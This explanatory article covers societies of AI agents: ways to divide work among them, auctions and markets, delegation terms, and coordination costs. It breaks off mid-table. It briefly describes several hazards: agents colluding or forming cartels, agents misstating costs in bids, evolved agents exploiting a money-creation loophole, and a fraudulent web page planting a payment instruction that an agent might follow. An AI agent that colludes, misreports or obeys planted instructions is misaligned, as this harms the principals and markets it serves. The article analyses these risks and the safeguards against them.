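# Societies of AI agents: division of labour, competition and their place in human civilisation

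## What is a society of AI agents?

A society of AI agents is a large population of autonomous AI systems that have their own objectives and interact over time under shared rules. Computer scientists, economists and AI safety researchers use the phrase, some more strictly than others. It can refer to Project Sid, a simulation of agents living together in the video game Minecraft, to Moltbook, a social network where agents write the posts, or to a future economy in which agents buy and sell on behalf of people and companies. Interest has grown because agents are starting to interact with one another outside the laboratory. According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, interactions between agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes them go well.

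### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text until it can continue a passage much as a person would. Further training teaches it to answer requests. On its own it only produces text, so if someone with a leaking tap asked it to get a plumber on Thursday for no more than £150, it could only give advice about plumbers.

To get the tap mended, a second program runs the model in a loop. It sends the model the request and a list of tools, which are other programs the model can operate by writing short commands, such as a web search, a calendar, an email account and a payment service. The model writes a command to search for plumbers nearby. The second program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model reads them and writes its next command, perhaps to check whether anyone is at home on Thursday. The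 loop continues until the model makes a booking or stops without making one. The model and its loop together are an AI agent. Anthropic's short definition, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, is language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The householder is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. Each turn of the loop uses compute, the processing capacity the model runs on. Suppliers usually charge for compute by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

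### A team and a society

The agent could split the job among copies of itself. One could read reviews, another could compare prices, and an orchestrator (the agent or program that assigns the parts and combines the results) could make the choice. They would all work for the householder. Commercial products already worked this way in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Claude Research, which coordinates several instances of one model, and Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work in parallel on the same task.

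Suppose the plumbing firm also has an agent, whose job is to fill the firm's diary at the best price it can get. The two agents must agree on a time and a price, and every pound off the bill benefits the household at the firm's expense. If thousands of households and a few hundred firms use such agents, the agents together make up a good part of a city's market for repairs.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls the failures of these two arrangements miscoordination and conflict. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal, as when two helpers each book a plumber for the same job. Conflict is the same failure among agents whose goals differ. Better instructions might fix miscoordination but can leave conflict unresolved, because each agent may be doing exactly what its principal wants while the principals want incompatible things.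 The report also names collusion, where agents cooperate although the public would rather they competed. On present evidence, agents are better suited to teams. Anthropic finds that they work together efficiently when one agent can treat another as a tool, with a defined input and output, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

### Four properties

A society of agents needs more than different principals. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the South Korean university KAIST, proposes that a population of agents must have four properties to count as a society: individualised objectives, rules and governance, autonomy, and scale with complexity. The paper explains each property through cases that lack it.

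Agents have individualised objectives if each could act on its own objective even when this brings it into conflict with the others. Traders in a market may all want profit and still meet this condition, because each wants its own profit and can pursue it at the expense of the other traders or against the aims of the platform. A coding team in which one agent plans, a second executes the plan and a third reviews the result does not meet it. The three agents have different roles, but none has any goal apart from the finished program, so Lee and colleagues treat the whole team as the smallest unit that acts independently.

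Rules and governance cover which actions agents may take, what information they can see, who settles their disputes and what happens when one breaks a rule. Agents that act for their users across the open internet, posting and negotiating through any available channel, might meet constantly without forming a society in this sense. Lee and colleagues draw here on social contract theory, in which a society rests on constraints that its members accept as the terms of living together, and on institutional economics, which studies how rules and norms determine what kinds of exchange can last.

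The algorithms that trade on stock exchanges are a harder case, because they operate in large numbers under strict regulation and each trades for its own firm's profit. But they lack autonomy, because they carry out strategies that people programmed in advance. If there is a society on the exchange, its members are the firms. An autonomous agent may take a broad goal from its principal, but it must make most of the decisions about how to reach that goal.

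Two agents haggling over a price can have all three of these properties and still be too few to form a society. Communities, cascades of opinion and complex market movements need more than two or three parties. Commercial chatbots serve billions of users, but they produce no collective behaviour because they neither form lasting relationships with one another nor influence one another. The fourth property is therefore a large population with sustained interaction, enough of both to produce patterns that cannot be deduced by studying the members individually.

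Lee and colleagues conclude that no existing system has all four. The best-known simulated town, which Park and colleagues built in 2023, had autonomous agents, but only a few dozen of them, and they shared cooperative goals. A later simulation by Piao and colleagues reached 10,000 agents but still had cooperative goals and rules fixed by the designers. Pricing experiments give agents opposing interests, but often include only two agents in the market. Moltbook has enough agents, but it is unclear from its public record how far they decide for themselves and how far their users tell them what to post.

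### Is the test too strict?

Parts of the test are hard to apply. Lee and colleagues set no minimum population. Their reasoning about autonomy also applies more widely than they acknowledge. The householder's agent works under a price limit that the householder chose, and it haggles as a developer trained it to. By the reasoning that assigns the stock exchange to the trading firms, one could assign the repair market to the households and the plumbers. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), which compares language-model agents with older agent software, raises the related doubt that an agent that depends on prompts, the written instructions it receives, is autonomous only in a qualified sense. Rules also exist on the open internet, where contract and consumer law bind the agents' principals. Order doesn't require a platform either, since human communities kept it by custom long before platforms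 existed.

It therefore seems better to treat autonomy and governance as matters of degree. Lee and colleagues partly do so, since they want researchers to turn the properties into adjustable quantities, such as measuring autonomy by the range of actions open to an agent. They do not claim their list is complete, and they write that weaker forms of agent society are already in industrial use.

A much looser definition has its own drawback. *What Do We Need for an Agentic Society?* (Ko and Jin, 2026) applies the term to everyday objects that sense, judge and act together in ways no single object could. Its example is a set of objects that help a teenager who suffers from bullying and depression. Because these objects all look after one person, they resemble the householder's team of helpers more than the repair market. A definition that covers both makes it easy to overlook conflict between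 principals, which raises many of the hard questions about rules and responsibility.

A different objection is that "society" is only a metaphor. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) start from a standard account in which intelligent agents react to their surroundings, take the initiative and behave socially. They accept that language models do the first two, but find little social behaviour, which would mean reasoning about what other agents want, negotiating with them and winning their cooperation. Developers train each model in isolation to answer users, then use an orchestrator or a script to make the models cooperate, and many of the resulting systems amount to a majority vote. *LLM-enabled Social Agents* (2026) likewise argues that an agent that converses fluently is not social unless it also acts in relation to roles, norms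 and relationships.

This is a strong argument against calling a scripted workflow a society, but a weaker one against the idea of an agent society. The deficiency lies partly in training, which can change. Anthropic found in 2026 that successive models differed strikingly in how they coordinated on shared code. Simulations had also shown, decades before language models, that a population can produce social patterns even when its members understand nothing about one another.

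### Earlier artificial societies

In the 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling moved pennies and dimes around a checkerboard according to simple rules and found that a slight preference for neighbours of one's own kind could lead to extreme segregation. MIT Technology Review's *Artifical Societies* (1997) counts this among the forerunners of Sugarscape, the program Epstein and Axtell (1996) used in *Growing Artificial Societies* to grow social behaviour on a computer. Each Sugarscape agent has a certain range of vision and metabolism. It goes to the spot with the most sugar it can see and eats the sugar there. It burns sugar as it moves and dies if it runs out.

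Wealth became very unequal in run after run. When Epstein and Axtell introduced seasons, some agents migrated. When the researchers added a second good, spice, and allowed trade, a market formed. One population with poor vision and a high metabolism died out every time until the researchers let its members trade, after which it survived in long cycles of growth and decline. The market reached equilibrium, where supply matches demand, when agents lived for ever and had fixed tastes, but never when they had finite lives and changing preferences.

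These agents have hardly any autonomy by Lee and colleagues' standard, since they follow a fixed rule. Yet describing their history still requires words such as "trade" and "inequality", which describe a population and have no meaning for a single agent. The simulations show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern, but not that human societies produce it in the same way. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns against over-interpreting simulations with language models, whose agents seem much more human.

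An older line of work treated programs as real participants in an economy and did not try to imitate people. In the Contract Net protocol of 1980, programs bid for tasks. *Markets and Computation* (1988), by Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, proposed that programs should also buy and sell the processor time and storage they run on. The owner of a machine would charge each program for what it used, and the program would pass the cost on to whomever it served, perhaps with a royalty added, so that the final user paid for everything. One reason for the proposal was that ordinary scheduling gives every process an equal turn, so a program that divides itself into ten processes gets ten turns and makes everyone else wait longer. Under a price system, the program would have to pay for all ten turns.

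*Markets and Computation* (1988) comes close to the present idea of an agent society because it describes an open system in which software serves different owners with different goals. The money in this system ultimately comes from people, so a ring of programs that merely reward one another will go broke, as Miller and Drexler argue in a companion paper, *Comparative Ecology*. The system was a proposal, and part of *Markets and Computation* tries to explain why nobody had yet built one. Miller and Drexler expected the first participants to be far simpler than people, and they cited laboratory auctions in which software with simple decision rules traded about as efficiently as humans.

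### How agents differ from human workers

A plumbing firm that wants a second plumber has to find one or spend several years training one, but it can run fifty copies of its booking agent on the afternoon the pipes freeze and return to one by evening. Miller and Drexler noted that a workforce of copies can grow almost instantly and shrink "without human anguish". Hammond and colleagues give an economic reason for this: developers can spread the enormous expense of training an advanced model over millions of instances. The supply of such labour depends on available compute. We learn little from counting agents, since a thousand of them may be one model working for one principal.

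An agent's principal pays for compute instead of a wage. The price of compute has to cover chips, electricity and the supplier's margin, whereas a wage has to support a person. Agents can still be too expensive for some jobs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and systems of several agents about fifteen times as many, so a task had to be valuable enough to justify the bill.

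Agents also work at machine speed, while the institutions around them assume that oversight at human speed is enough. Human organisations spend much of their time in meetings before they act. Anthropic observes that passing on what it knows takes an agent about as much effort as acting on it, which changes when it is worth consulting anyone. Agents today also enter markets without a reputation to lose or a court to appeal to.

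Hadfield and Koh (2025) caution in *An Economy of AI Agents* that how developers build AI systems can make agents behave differently from what economic theory predicts. They also explain why economists might still use their existing models and treat agents as if they were people, despite these differences. Language models have learned from economics textbooks and can behave like the rational actors described there in matters of choice, risk and time.

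Shared training is one likely source of such a gap. People who face the same problem tend to try different things, and some of their mistakes cancel out. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, and 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, several agents with no guidance on subject matter titled their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". These coincidences are harmless, but many agents can make the same bad decision in the same way. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers, though still less than among people in the same situation.

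## How can work be divided among many agents?

Suppose the leaking tap has now ruined the kitchen floor. The household needs a plumber, then a floor fitter, and an insurance claim with photographs and two written quotes. One agent could handle all this in sequence. If several agents share the job, somebody has to decide who does which part and whether each result is good enough. The agents also need a way to carry on when one of them stops halfway. An orchestrator can make these decisions centrally. Alternatively, agents can bid for tasks in a market or pick them from a shared board.

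### An orchestrator

To split the job, the orchestrator first works out which parts depend on others. The fitter cannot start until the plumber has finished, but one helper can collect quotes while another fills in the claim form. The orchestrator gives each helper a task and the material it needs. When the results come back, it checks them, sends back any that fail and merges the rest into a schedule of visits and a finished claim.

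How well an orchestrator can check the results depends on how it split the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a rule called contract-first decomposition. The orchestrator hands over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise splits it again until someone can. "Sort out the floor" is too vague to pass this test, but "Get two quotes that state the total price and a starting date" passes because the orchestrator can check the quotes for both details. The rule suits programming, where automated tests can check each piece of code. It helps less with work that is no easier to judge in smaller pieces. If two helpers each wrote half of a letter to the insurer, checking the halves separately would not show whether the whole letter was persuasive.

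An orchestrator needs to know what each helper can do, what it is working on and how far it has got. This is fairly easy when the helpers are copies of one model, and harder when they come from different developers. The orchestrator can wait for finished results or monitor the work as it happens. Monitoring takes more resources, and Tomašev and colleagues recommend it for long or critical tasks, or where the method matters as much as the result.

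If a helper stops responding, overspends or returns work that fails a check, the orchestrator can cancel the task and give it to another helper. Tomašev and colleagues would let it do so automatically only when the task is reversible. A second helper can redraft an email, but if the first stopped responding while booking a plumber, its replacement must find out whether a plumber is already coming. When a critical task is irreversible, the orchestrator should stop the work or call in a person.

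The orchestrator is a single point of failure. If it stops, the job stops, and if it misunderstands the request, every helper works from the same misunderstanding. It can also become a bottleneck. Management researchers use the term "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the term to orchestrators, which are limited by computation and delay rather than by attention, as human managers are.

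### Inviting bids

A market spreads these decisions among the agents. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, set out a procedure for a network of computers, or nodes, that shared no memory and had no central controller. His example was a simulated network that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. Some nodes had sensors but little processing power, and others had processing power but no sensors, so the two kinds had to find each other.

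A node with a task becomes its manager and broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should contain and a deadline. In the simulation, node 25 needed signals from its surroundings. It invited bids only from nodes in the same area that had a sensor, and asked them to give their position and list their sensors.

Each idle node then ranks the task announcements it has received and bids for the one it ranks highest. The sensor nodes ranked the nearest manager highest because communication would be easier, and each waited until just before the deadline to bid, in case a nearer manager announced a task. Node 42 bid by sending its position and the details of its three sensors.

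The manager then awards the contract. Node 25 needed sensors that were well spread out and of several types, so it gave distance less weight than the bidders did. It gave node 42 a contract to supply data from two of its three sensors. The contractor then reports its results, in instalments or all at once, and the manager processes them. The manager can also end a contract early.

A node can manage one task while it works as a contractor on another. A contractor can therefore split its task, announce the parts and manage the nodes that win them. This produces a hierarchy much like an orchestrator's, but a new one forms for each job.

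The manager doesn't need to know which nodes exist or which are free, because each node supplies the relevant facts about itself. But the network has to carry many more messages. Smith therefore thought the procedure suited fairly large tasks, where negotiation would not use up the time saved by sharing the work. A manager that already knew the right node could award it the contract directly.

Sometimes no node bids on a task, which may be because all of them are busy, none are eligible, or all prefer other work. Smith let the manager ask the nodes why, since the manager should wait if they are busy but relax its conditions if they are ineligible. When the whole network is overloaded, idle nodes can instead advertise themselves to managers.

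If a contractor fails, its manager can detect this and announce the task again. No single failure can block all negotiation, but if a manager fails, its contractors have nobody to report to.

The protocol has no safeguard against dishonest bids. It hardly needed one, because Smith's bids described equipment and contained no prices, and all the nodes served the same system, so a node gained nothing by exaggerating. The same is true of the householder's team of helpers, but an agent that bids on behalf of a flooring firm has a reason to misstate its costs.

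### An auction with numbers

Suppose three firms could replace a household's kitchen floor, and the job would cost them £400, £600 and £700 respectively. Each firm's agent knows that firm's cost. The household's agent wants to hire the firm with the lowest cost but cannot see any of the costs.

The buyer could choose the lowest bid and pay that amount. The agent with a cost of 4 would then try to bid just below 6, which requires it to guess what its rivals will do. If it guessed badly and bid 6.50, the rival with a cost of 6 could win, and the job would cost 2 more than necessary.

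In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder still wins, but the buyer pays it the second-lowest bid. If all three agents bid their true costs, the agent with a cost of 4 wins, receives 6 and gains 2. The table shows what happens when one agent changes its bid while the other two still bid their true costs.

| True cost | Bid | Outcome | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | wins and receives 6 | 2 |
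| 4 | 3 | wins and receives 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 6.50 | loses to the bid of 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | loses to the bid of 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | wins and receives 4 | −2 |

In general, an agent can't do better than to bid its true cost. Let *c* be that cost and *m* the lowest bid among its rivals. The agent gains *m* − *c* if it wins and nothing if it loses. Its own bid affects whether it wins, but not the size of that gain. It wants to win when *m* is greater than *c* and lose when *m* is smaller, and bidding exactly *c* achieves both, whatever the rivals do. The household pays 6 for a job that costs the firm 4, but it gets the cheapest firm without having to investigate anyone's costs.

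The argument assumes that each agent knows its own cost. If all three are guessing at the same hidden damage under the floorboards, the lowest guess is probably too low, and a sensible agent will bid somewhat above its own estimate. The agents must also bid independently. If the agent with a cost of 6 agrees with the winner to stay out, the payment rises to 7 and the two can share the extra 1. The buyer must be honest too, because it could cut the payment from 6 to 4.10 by placing a fake bid of 4.10.

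The bids must also be for the same work. A firm that plans to lay new boards over wet timber might have a cost of only 2 and would win. Each agent must care only about its profit on this one job, since a new firm might bid below cost to build a reputation. The winner must also be unable to walk away. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent that abandons a task should pay any increase in price when the buyer auctions it again. Here the firm with a cost of 6 would win the second auction and receive 7, so the firm that walked away would owe 1.

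### Buying the right to act

The flooring job has one winner and one result, but often several agents contribute steps to a solution whose value is known only at the end. If a planner, an executor and a verifier solve a mathematics problem together, it is hard to tell how much credit each deserves. *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a separate auction for every step.

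In one auction-based system, the agents all run on the same unchanged language model and differ only in their prompts. One prompt describes when the agent should wake up, and another what it should do. Each agent also has a fixed bid and some wealth. At every step, the agents whose wake-up conditions are met enter their bids, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first. In the simplest case, the only reward comes when the task is finished and goes to the agent that acted last.

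Suppose the planner bids 2, the executor bids 5, the verifier bids 8 and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5 from the executor, a gain of 3. The executor pays 5 and receives 8 from the verifier, also a gain of 3. The verifier pays 8 and receives the reward of 10, a gain of 2. If the answer is wrong, the verifier loses 8 while the other two keep their gains. But over many tasks, a verifier that keeps buying bad work goes bankrupt, and then nobody pays the executor 8 for its step, so the loss gradually passes back to the agent that caused it.

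Every agent also pays rent periodically, so agents lose wealth slowly if they never act. The system removes agents that run out of money. It creates new ones either by making a small change to a wealthy agent's prompts, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by rewriting a failed agent's prompts to correct what went wrong, which they call exploration. The first time a new agent is eligible to act, the system guarantees it one trial by setting its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, and that bid never changes afterwards.

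These fixed bids can still come to reflect what a step is worth, because the population changes even though the individual agents do not. An agent that bids too much loses money and disappears. One that bids too little grows rich and is likely to have offspring, which outbid it slightly and take its work. Qi and colleagues prove that, for a situation that keeps recurring, the highest surviving bid β ends up within a narrow range:

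V* − ε ≤ β ≤ V*

Here V* is the expected income of the best possible agent for that situation, including what the next agent will pay it, and ε is the most by which a newcomer can outbid the others. The proof assumes that payoffs stay stable and that nearly ideal agents have a chance of appearing whenever bids are too low. The second assumption is hard to meet because a language model has to write those agents' prompts. The result also describes the long run, while the mathematics experiment used only 100 training problems.

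Unlike in the flooring auction, the winner here pays its own bid, and no agent chooses its bid. The argument for truthful bidding therefore doesn't apply, and bankruptcy corrects the bids instead.

### What Economy of Minds owes to Baum

The system descends from Eric Baum's Hayek machine of the 1990s, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people use knowledge that no central authority could gather. Baum reported in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the price of an agent's turn came to estimate the future reward from using that agent. The market then picked the agent with the highest estimate, and a new agent could enter only if it was expected to do better than its direct competitors.

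*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in which each agent was a small computer program. An agent simulated its action, estimated the value of the result and bid that amount, up to its total wealth. The winner paid the previous winner, as in Economy of Minds. A rich agent created a mutated copy of itself, gave it some starting capital and took a share of its profits.

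Qi and colleagues replace these programs with prompted language models, so most changes to an agent are deliberate edits rather than the random code changes Baum and Durdanovic used. They also use fixed bids, which worked better than letting the language model set them or making them proportional to wealth. They connect this with Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

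Baum and Durdanovic tested their economy on a puzzle in which a program must copy a stack of coloured blocks with only a few places to put them down. Starting from random code, the economy learned to solve almost all puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods solved stacks of eight at most. They attribute this to strict rules about money and property. Every payment went from one agent to another, and the winner of the last auction owned the whole puzzle until another agent bought it.

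They then deliberately broke the rules. Agents that could create money learned to do so and stopped solving hard puzzles. A tax that drained money too quickly reduced the population to more or less random agents. When the winner was drawn by a lottery weighted by bids, rather than being the highest bidder, the system never solved puzzles of more than six blocks.

These rules don't prevent cartels. In the analysis by Qi and colleagues, payments among a cartel's members cancel out, so a cartel that loses money in dealings with outsiders must eventually go bankrupt. One that at least breaks even can survive and might become a monopoly.

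### How well it worked

Qi and colleagues tested whether a market of deliberately limited agents could match a single agent with full access to the task, or other systems built for the same purpose. In mathematics, an agent could write at most 64 to 256 tokens at a time. In financial research, each agent had only one of the four tools.

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, with Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9%, single agent |
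| Questions on company filings | 60.0% after training | 45.0%, single agent; 50.0%, agents that debate |
| Open-ended science questions | 20.0% in the best run, 8.5% on average | 5.0% in the best run, 1.8% on average, self-improving agents |
| Chip design, energy multiplied by delay (lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1, single agent; 80.2, specialised search method |
| Cost of moving data between clouds (lower is better) | 657 in the best run, 673 on average | 930, program that evolves code |

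The market clearly improved the teams, whose agents had scored 15.9% on the mathematics problems before training. The evidence that the market beats a single capable agent is weaker. The 57.0% that Qi and colleagues emphasise comes from their best run, and the average of 43.9% is below the single agent's score. On the financial test, the market's lead over the debating agents was two questions out of 20. In chip design, a single agent using the same language model already had most of the advantage over the specialised method. The cloud result is more convincing, since the evolving program had 300 attempts and the market only 30.

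It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the auctions. Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the financial task, where the complete version averaged 52.5%. The average fell to 48.0% without auctions, 33.5% without exploitation, and 26.0% without exploration, the rewriting of failed agents. On this task, the turnover of agents mattered far more than the auctions. Auctions also add computation, because the language model has to check each agent's wake-up condition at every step.

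When Qi and colleagues added an agent with every tool to the market for the financial task, it multiplied briefly and then shrank back to a single copy, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. In the science task, the agents that carried out derivations gradually took on checks that verifiers had once performed, such as substituting a result back into the original equations. Shorter chains of agents then began to win the auctions.

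By Lee and colleagues' standard, this economy is still a team. The agents compete for money, but they have no principals of their own and all work on the experimenters' task. After training, the experimenters freeze the population and switch off the payments, so the auction only decides who acts next.

### A shared board

The household's agent could also post on a board that every helper can read, asking for a dated photograph of the damage. A helper with access to the family's photographs could then respond without anyone assigning it the task.

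In a blackboard system, AI agents work together by reading and adding to a shared record, without messaging one another. The design was already influential in the 1980s. *ARIADNE* (2026), which describes a system that writes code for programming competitions, explains that a blackboard is more than a common memory because agents use the hypotheses, constraints and partial results that build up on it to coordinate.

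*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (2025) describes a system that uses a shared board to find the right files in a large collection. Earlier systems mostly gave one agent all the candidate files to read at once. In this system, a main agent posts a description of what it needs on the board, and each of the other agents decides whether to take part. The main agent assigns no subtasks but remains responsible for the answer.

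This arrangement requires the least knowledge about other agents. An agent that posts a request must describe its need clearly, and each reader must judge whether it can help. This suits work where nobody knows which agents have the relevant knowledge. But Tomašev and colleagues note that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so the wrong helpers may volunteer. In an auction, an agent can at least lose money by overestimating itself. Reading the posts also takes work, since 20 agents that each read 50 posts make 1,000 readings in total.

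Agents can share the work of checking. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025), agents communicate only through a shared board and have no separate memories. A critic points out errors on the board and makes the agents responsible reconsider, while another agent looks for contradictions between messages. Scheduling is still centralised, because a control unit selects which agents act in each round.

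When agents share work by posting requests on a common board, they need a way to claim tasks, or two of them may each book a plumber for the same job. Claims should expire, because other agents will leave a claimed task alone even if the agent that claimed it has stopped working. An agent that never responds does little harm, since another can pick up the request, but if none does, the agent that posted it has to notice. False information is worse than no response, because every agent that reads the board may base its own work on it.

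### The terms of a delegation

However a task is assigned to an agent, both sides need to know what they have agreed. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish delegation from splitting up work, because delegation also transfers authority and responsibility. They propose a framework without testing it experimentally, but it gives a useful idea of what a delegation should state.

For the quotes, the household's agent might write: "Get two written quotes for replacing the kitchen floor by Friday. You may read the photographs and send emails, but you may not accept a quote or pay anyone. A quote counts if it gives the total price, the starting date and the name of the firm's insurer. You may use one other agent to search for firms, but you may not give it access to the email account."

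The first sentence states the task. A longer job would also need a budget, a schedule for progress reports, and instructions on whether the agent should follow fixed steps or choose its own. Tomašev and colleagues want the terms to protect both sides, for example by compensating the agent that took on the work if the other side cancels.

The second sentence gives the agent less authority than it could use. This limits the damage from the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate permissions. A fraudulent web page might contain an instruction to pay a deposit, but an agent without access to the bank account cannot follow it. For high-stakes work, Tomašev and colleagues would grant access only for the duration of the task and, where appropriate, require a person's approval.

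The third sentence is the acceptance test. The household's agent can apply this test itself, but it might need an independent expert to judge whether the new floor is sound. Another suggestion is to have several agents judge the work and reward those who agree with the majority. Their agreement is less reassuring if they all run on the same model, since they may all make the same mistake. For disputes, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a third party hold the payment for a fixed period in which the buyer can object.

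An agent that delegates part of its task should pass on only the permissions that part requires. It should also check the other agent's work and answer for it, so that the household that hired it can hold it responsible, and it can seek compensation from the agent it used. If every agent in a long chain just passes on its instructions, a small misunderstanding can be carried down the chain. "The cheapest insured firm" may reach the fourth agent as "the cheapest firm". Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to question ambiguous requests even when they look harmless.

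A household can't be expected to inspect the tenth agent in a chain of delegation. Tomašev and colleagues propose that, at certain points in the chain, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for new authority. If these points come too often, people may start approving requests without reading them.

All of this takes time and compute. Tomašev and colleagues accept that some tasks are too short, predictable and unimportant to justify it, and that an agent should do these itself. For example, looking up a plumber's telephone number takes less time than writing terms for another agent to do it.

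## When does dividing the work help, and when does it hurt?

Suppose an insurer has a backlog of claims that one agent would need 100 hours to check. Ten agents could each take a tenth of the files, but they would have to agree on who checks which files, apply the same standard to similar claims and notice when two claims concern the same burst pipe. The time and compute this takes, and the errors it introduces, are the coordination overhead, which grows with the size of the team.

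### A model of coordination cost

A simple formula shows how this cost can outweigh the benefit of more agents. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any experiment. If *n* agents share *W* hours of work equally, and each agent after the first adds *c* hours of coordination, the job takes this many hours:

T(n) = W/n + c(n − 1)

For the insurer, W is 100. If c is 1, a tenth agent reduces each agent's share of the files from 11.1 hours to 10, which saves slightly more than the hour of coordination it adds. An eleventh would save only 0.9 hours and still add one. The fastest team therefore has 10 agents and finishes in 19 hours. A team of 40 needs 41.5 hours, 39 of them spent on coordination. In general, the fastest team has close to √(W/c) agents.

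| Agents | Hours if c = 1 | Hours if c = 0.25 | Hours if c = 1 and 20 hours of the work must come last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 24 | 21 | 40 |
| 10 | 19 | 12.25 | 37 |
| 20 | 24 | 9.75 | 43 |
| 40 | 41.5 | 12.25 | 61 |

If c falls to 0.25, the best team size doubles to 20 agents and the total time drops to 9.75 hours. So the coordination time per agent has to fall by three-quarters to roughly halve the total time.

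The last column assumes that 20 of the 100 hours go into a summary report, which a single agent must write after the others have checked every file. The fastest team then takes about 37 hours. Even if coordination took no time, the work would take at least 20 hours, however many agents shared it.

In this model a single agent always costs least, so the insurer pays extra for speed. If it pays for all ten agents in the fastest team until the job is done, it pays for 190 agent-hours instead of 100.

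The formula assumes that each new agent adds the same amount of coordination, which is plausible if they all report to one orchestrator. If every agent has to coordinate with every other, coordination time rises much faster, because ten agents form 45 pairs. At one hour per pair, the fastest team has only five agents and takes 30 hours.

### Searching for flaws in software

A search for security flaws is almost as easy to divide as the insurer's files, because missing a flaw in one program doesn't spoil the search in another. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all received the same instructions and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison,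 Anthropic had agents search different sections of the code without contact with one another.

When the agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, the group with a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 100,000 tokens per flaw with the forum and 310,000 without it, so coordination appears to have tripled the number of flaws found per token.

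But the two groups did not search the same code. The independent agents had instructions to focus on each project's core directories. The group with a forum could look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and about half the flaws it found were outside the core. If those are excluded, it used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure. The remaining difference is small, given that one group found only 21 flaws.

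Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to choose where to look, which independent agents could have had too. Anthropic reports no run in which independent agents had that freedom and the same 27 million tokens. Such a run would show how much the forum contributed. The forum may have helped, since the agents that used it built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

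Anthropic also calls the methods largely complementary, because they found only 12 of the same flaws. But those were 12 of the 21 flaws the independent agents found, so their search added just nine to the other 266. The group with a forum was finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, and would have found about 64 more at that rate with the tokens the independent agents used.

### Building a game together

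A single large program is harder to divide. An agent that changes how characters carry objects in a game may break another agent's code for trading those objects. In Anthropic's second experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. To add something, an agent opened a pull request, which is a proposed change that takes effect once someone merges it into the main version of the program.

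The agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests as the groups grew, and the share fell steeply for two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, agents based on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

Agents based on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but largely by avoiding one another's files. Anthropic measured this by code sharing, the proportion of an agent's files that other agents had written, giving more weight to files where the agent itself had written more. An agent scores zero if no other agent has worked on its files. The median agent based on either model kept a very high share of its files to itself. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, combined a high rate of merging with relatively high code sharing.

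These models lowered c in the formula in different ways. Agents that keep to their own files have less to coordinate, but this works only while the program divides neatly into files. Sonnet 5 seems to have handled the overlaps better.

Assigned roles made little difference. Some groups were only told to form teams and work together. Others were given a list of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing, or had a single agent as chief executive assigning work. All three arrangements produced bad games, with baffling interfaces and steep learning curves, and none of the games ran at a speed suited to human players. Anthropic attributes this to the models' poor taste and their need for human direction. A high rate of merging therefore shows that agents can combine their changes, but not that the result is good. The smallest group had ten agents, so the experiment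 also can't show whether a single agent would have built a better game.

### One agent or several on the same budget

In both experiments, a larger group could use more compute. To test whether the division of labour itself helps, researchers have to give a team and a single agent the same total budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues from Google and MIT set out to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. They kept the instructions and tools the same and tested 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement.

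They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, most of which had three working agents. Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers without comparing them. Debating agents exchanged arguments over several rounds until they agreed on an answer. Helpers in an orchestrated team communicated only with the orchestrator, while those in a hybrid team could also message one another. The table shows average success rates across the models.

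| Task | Single agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
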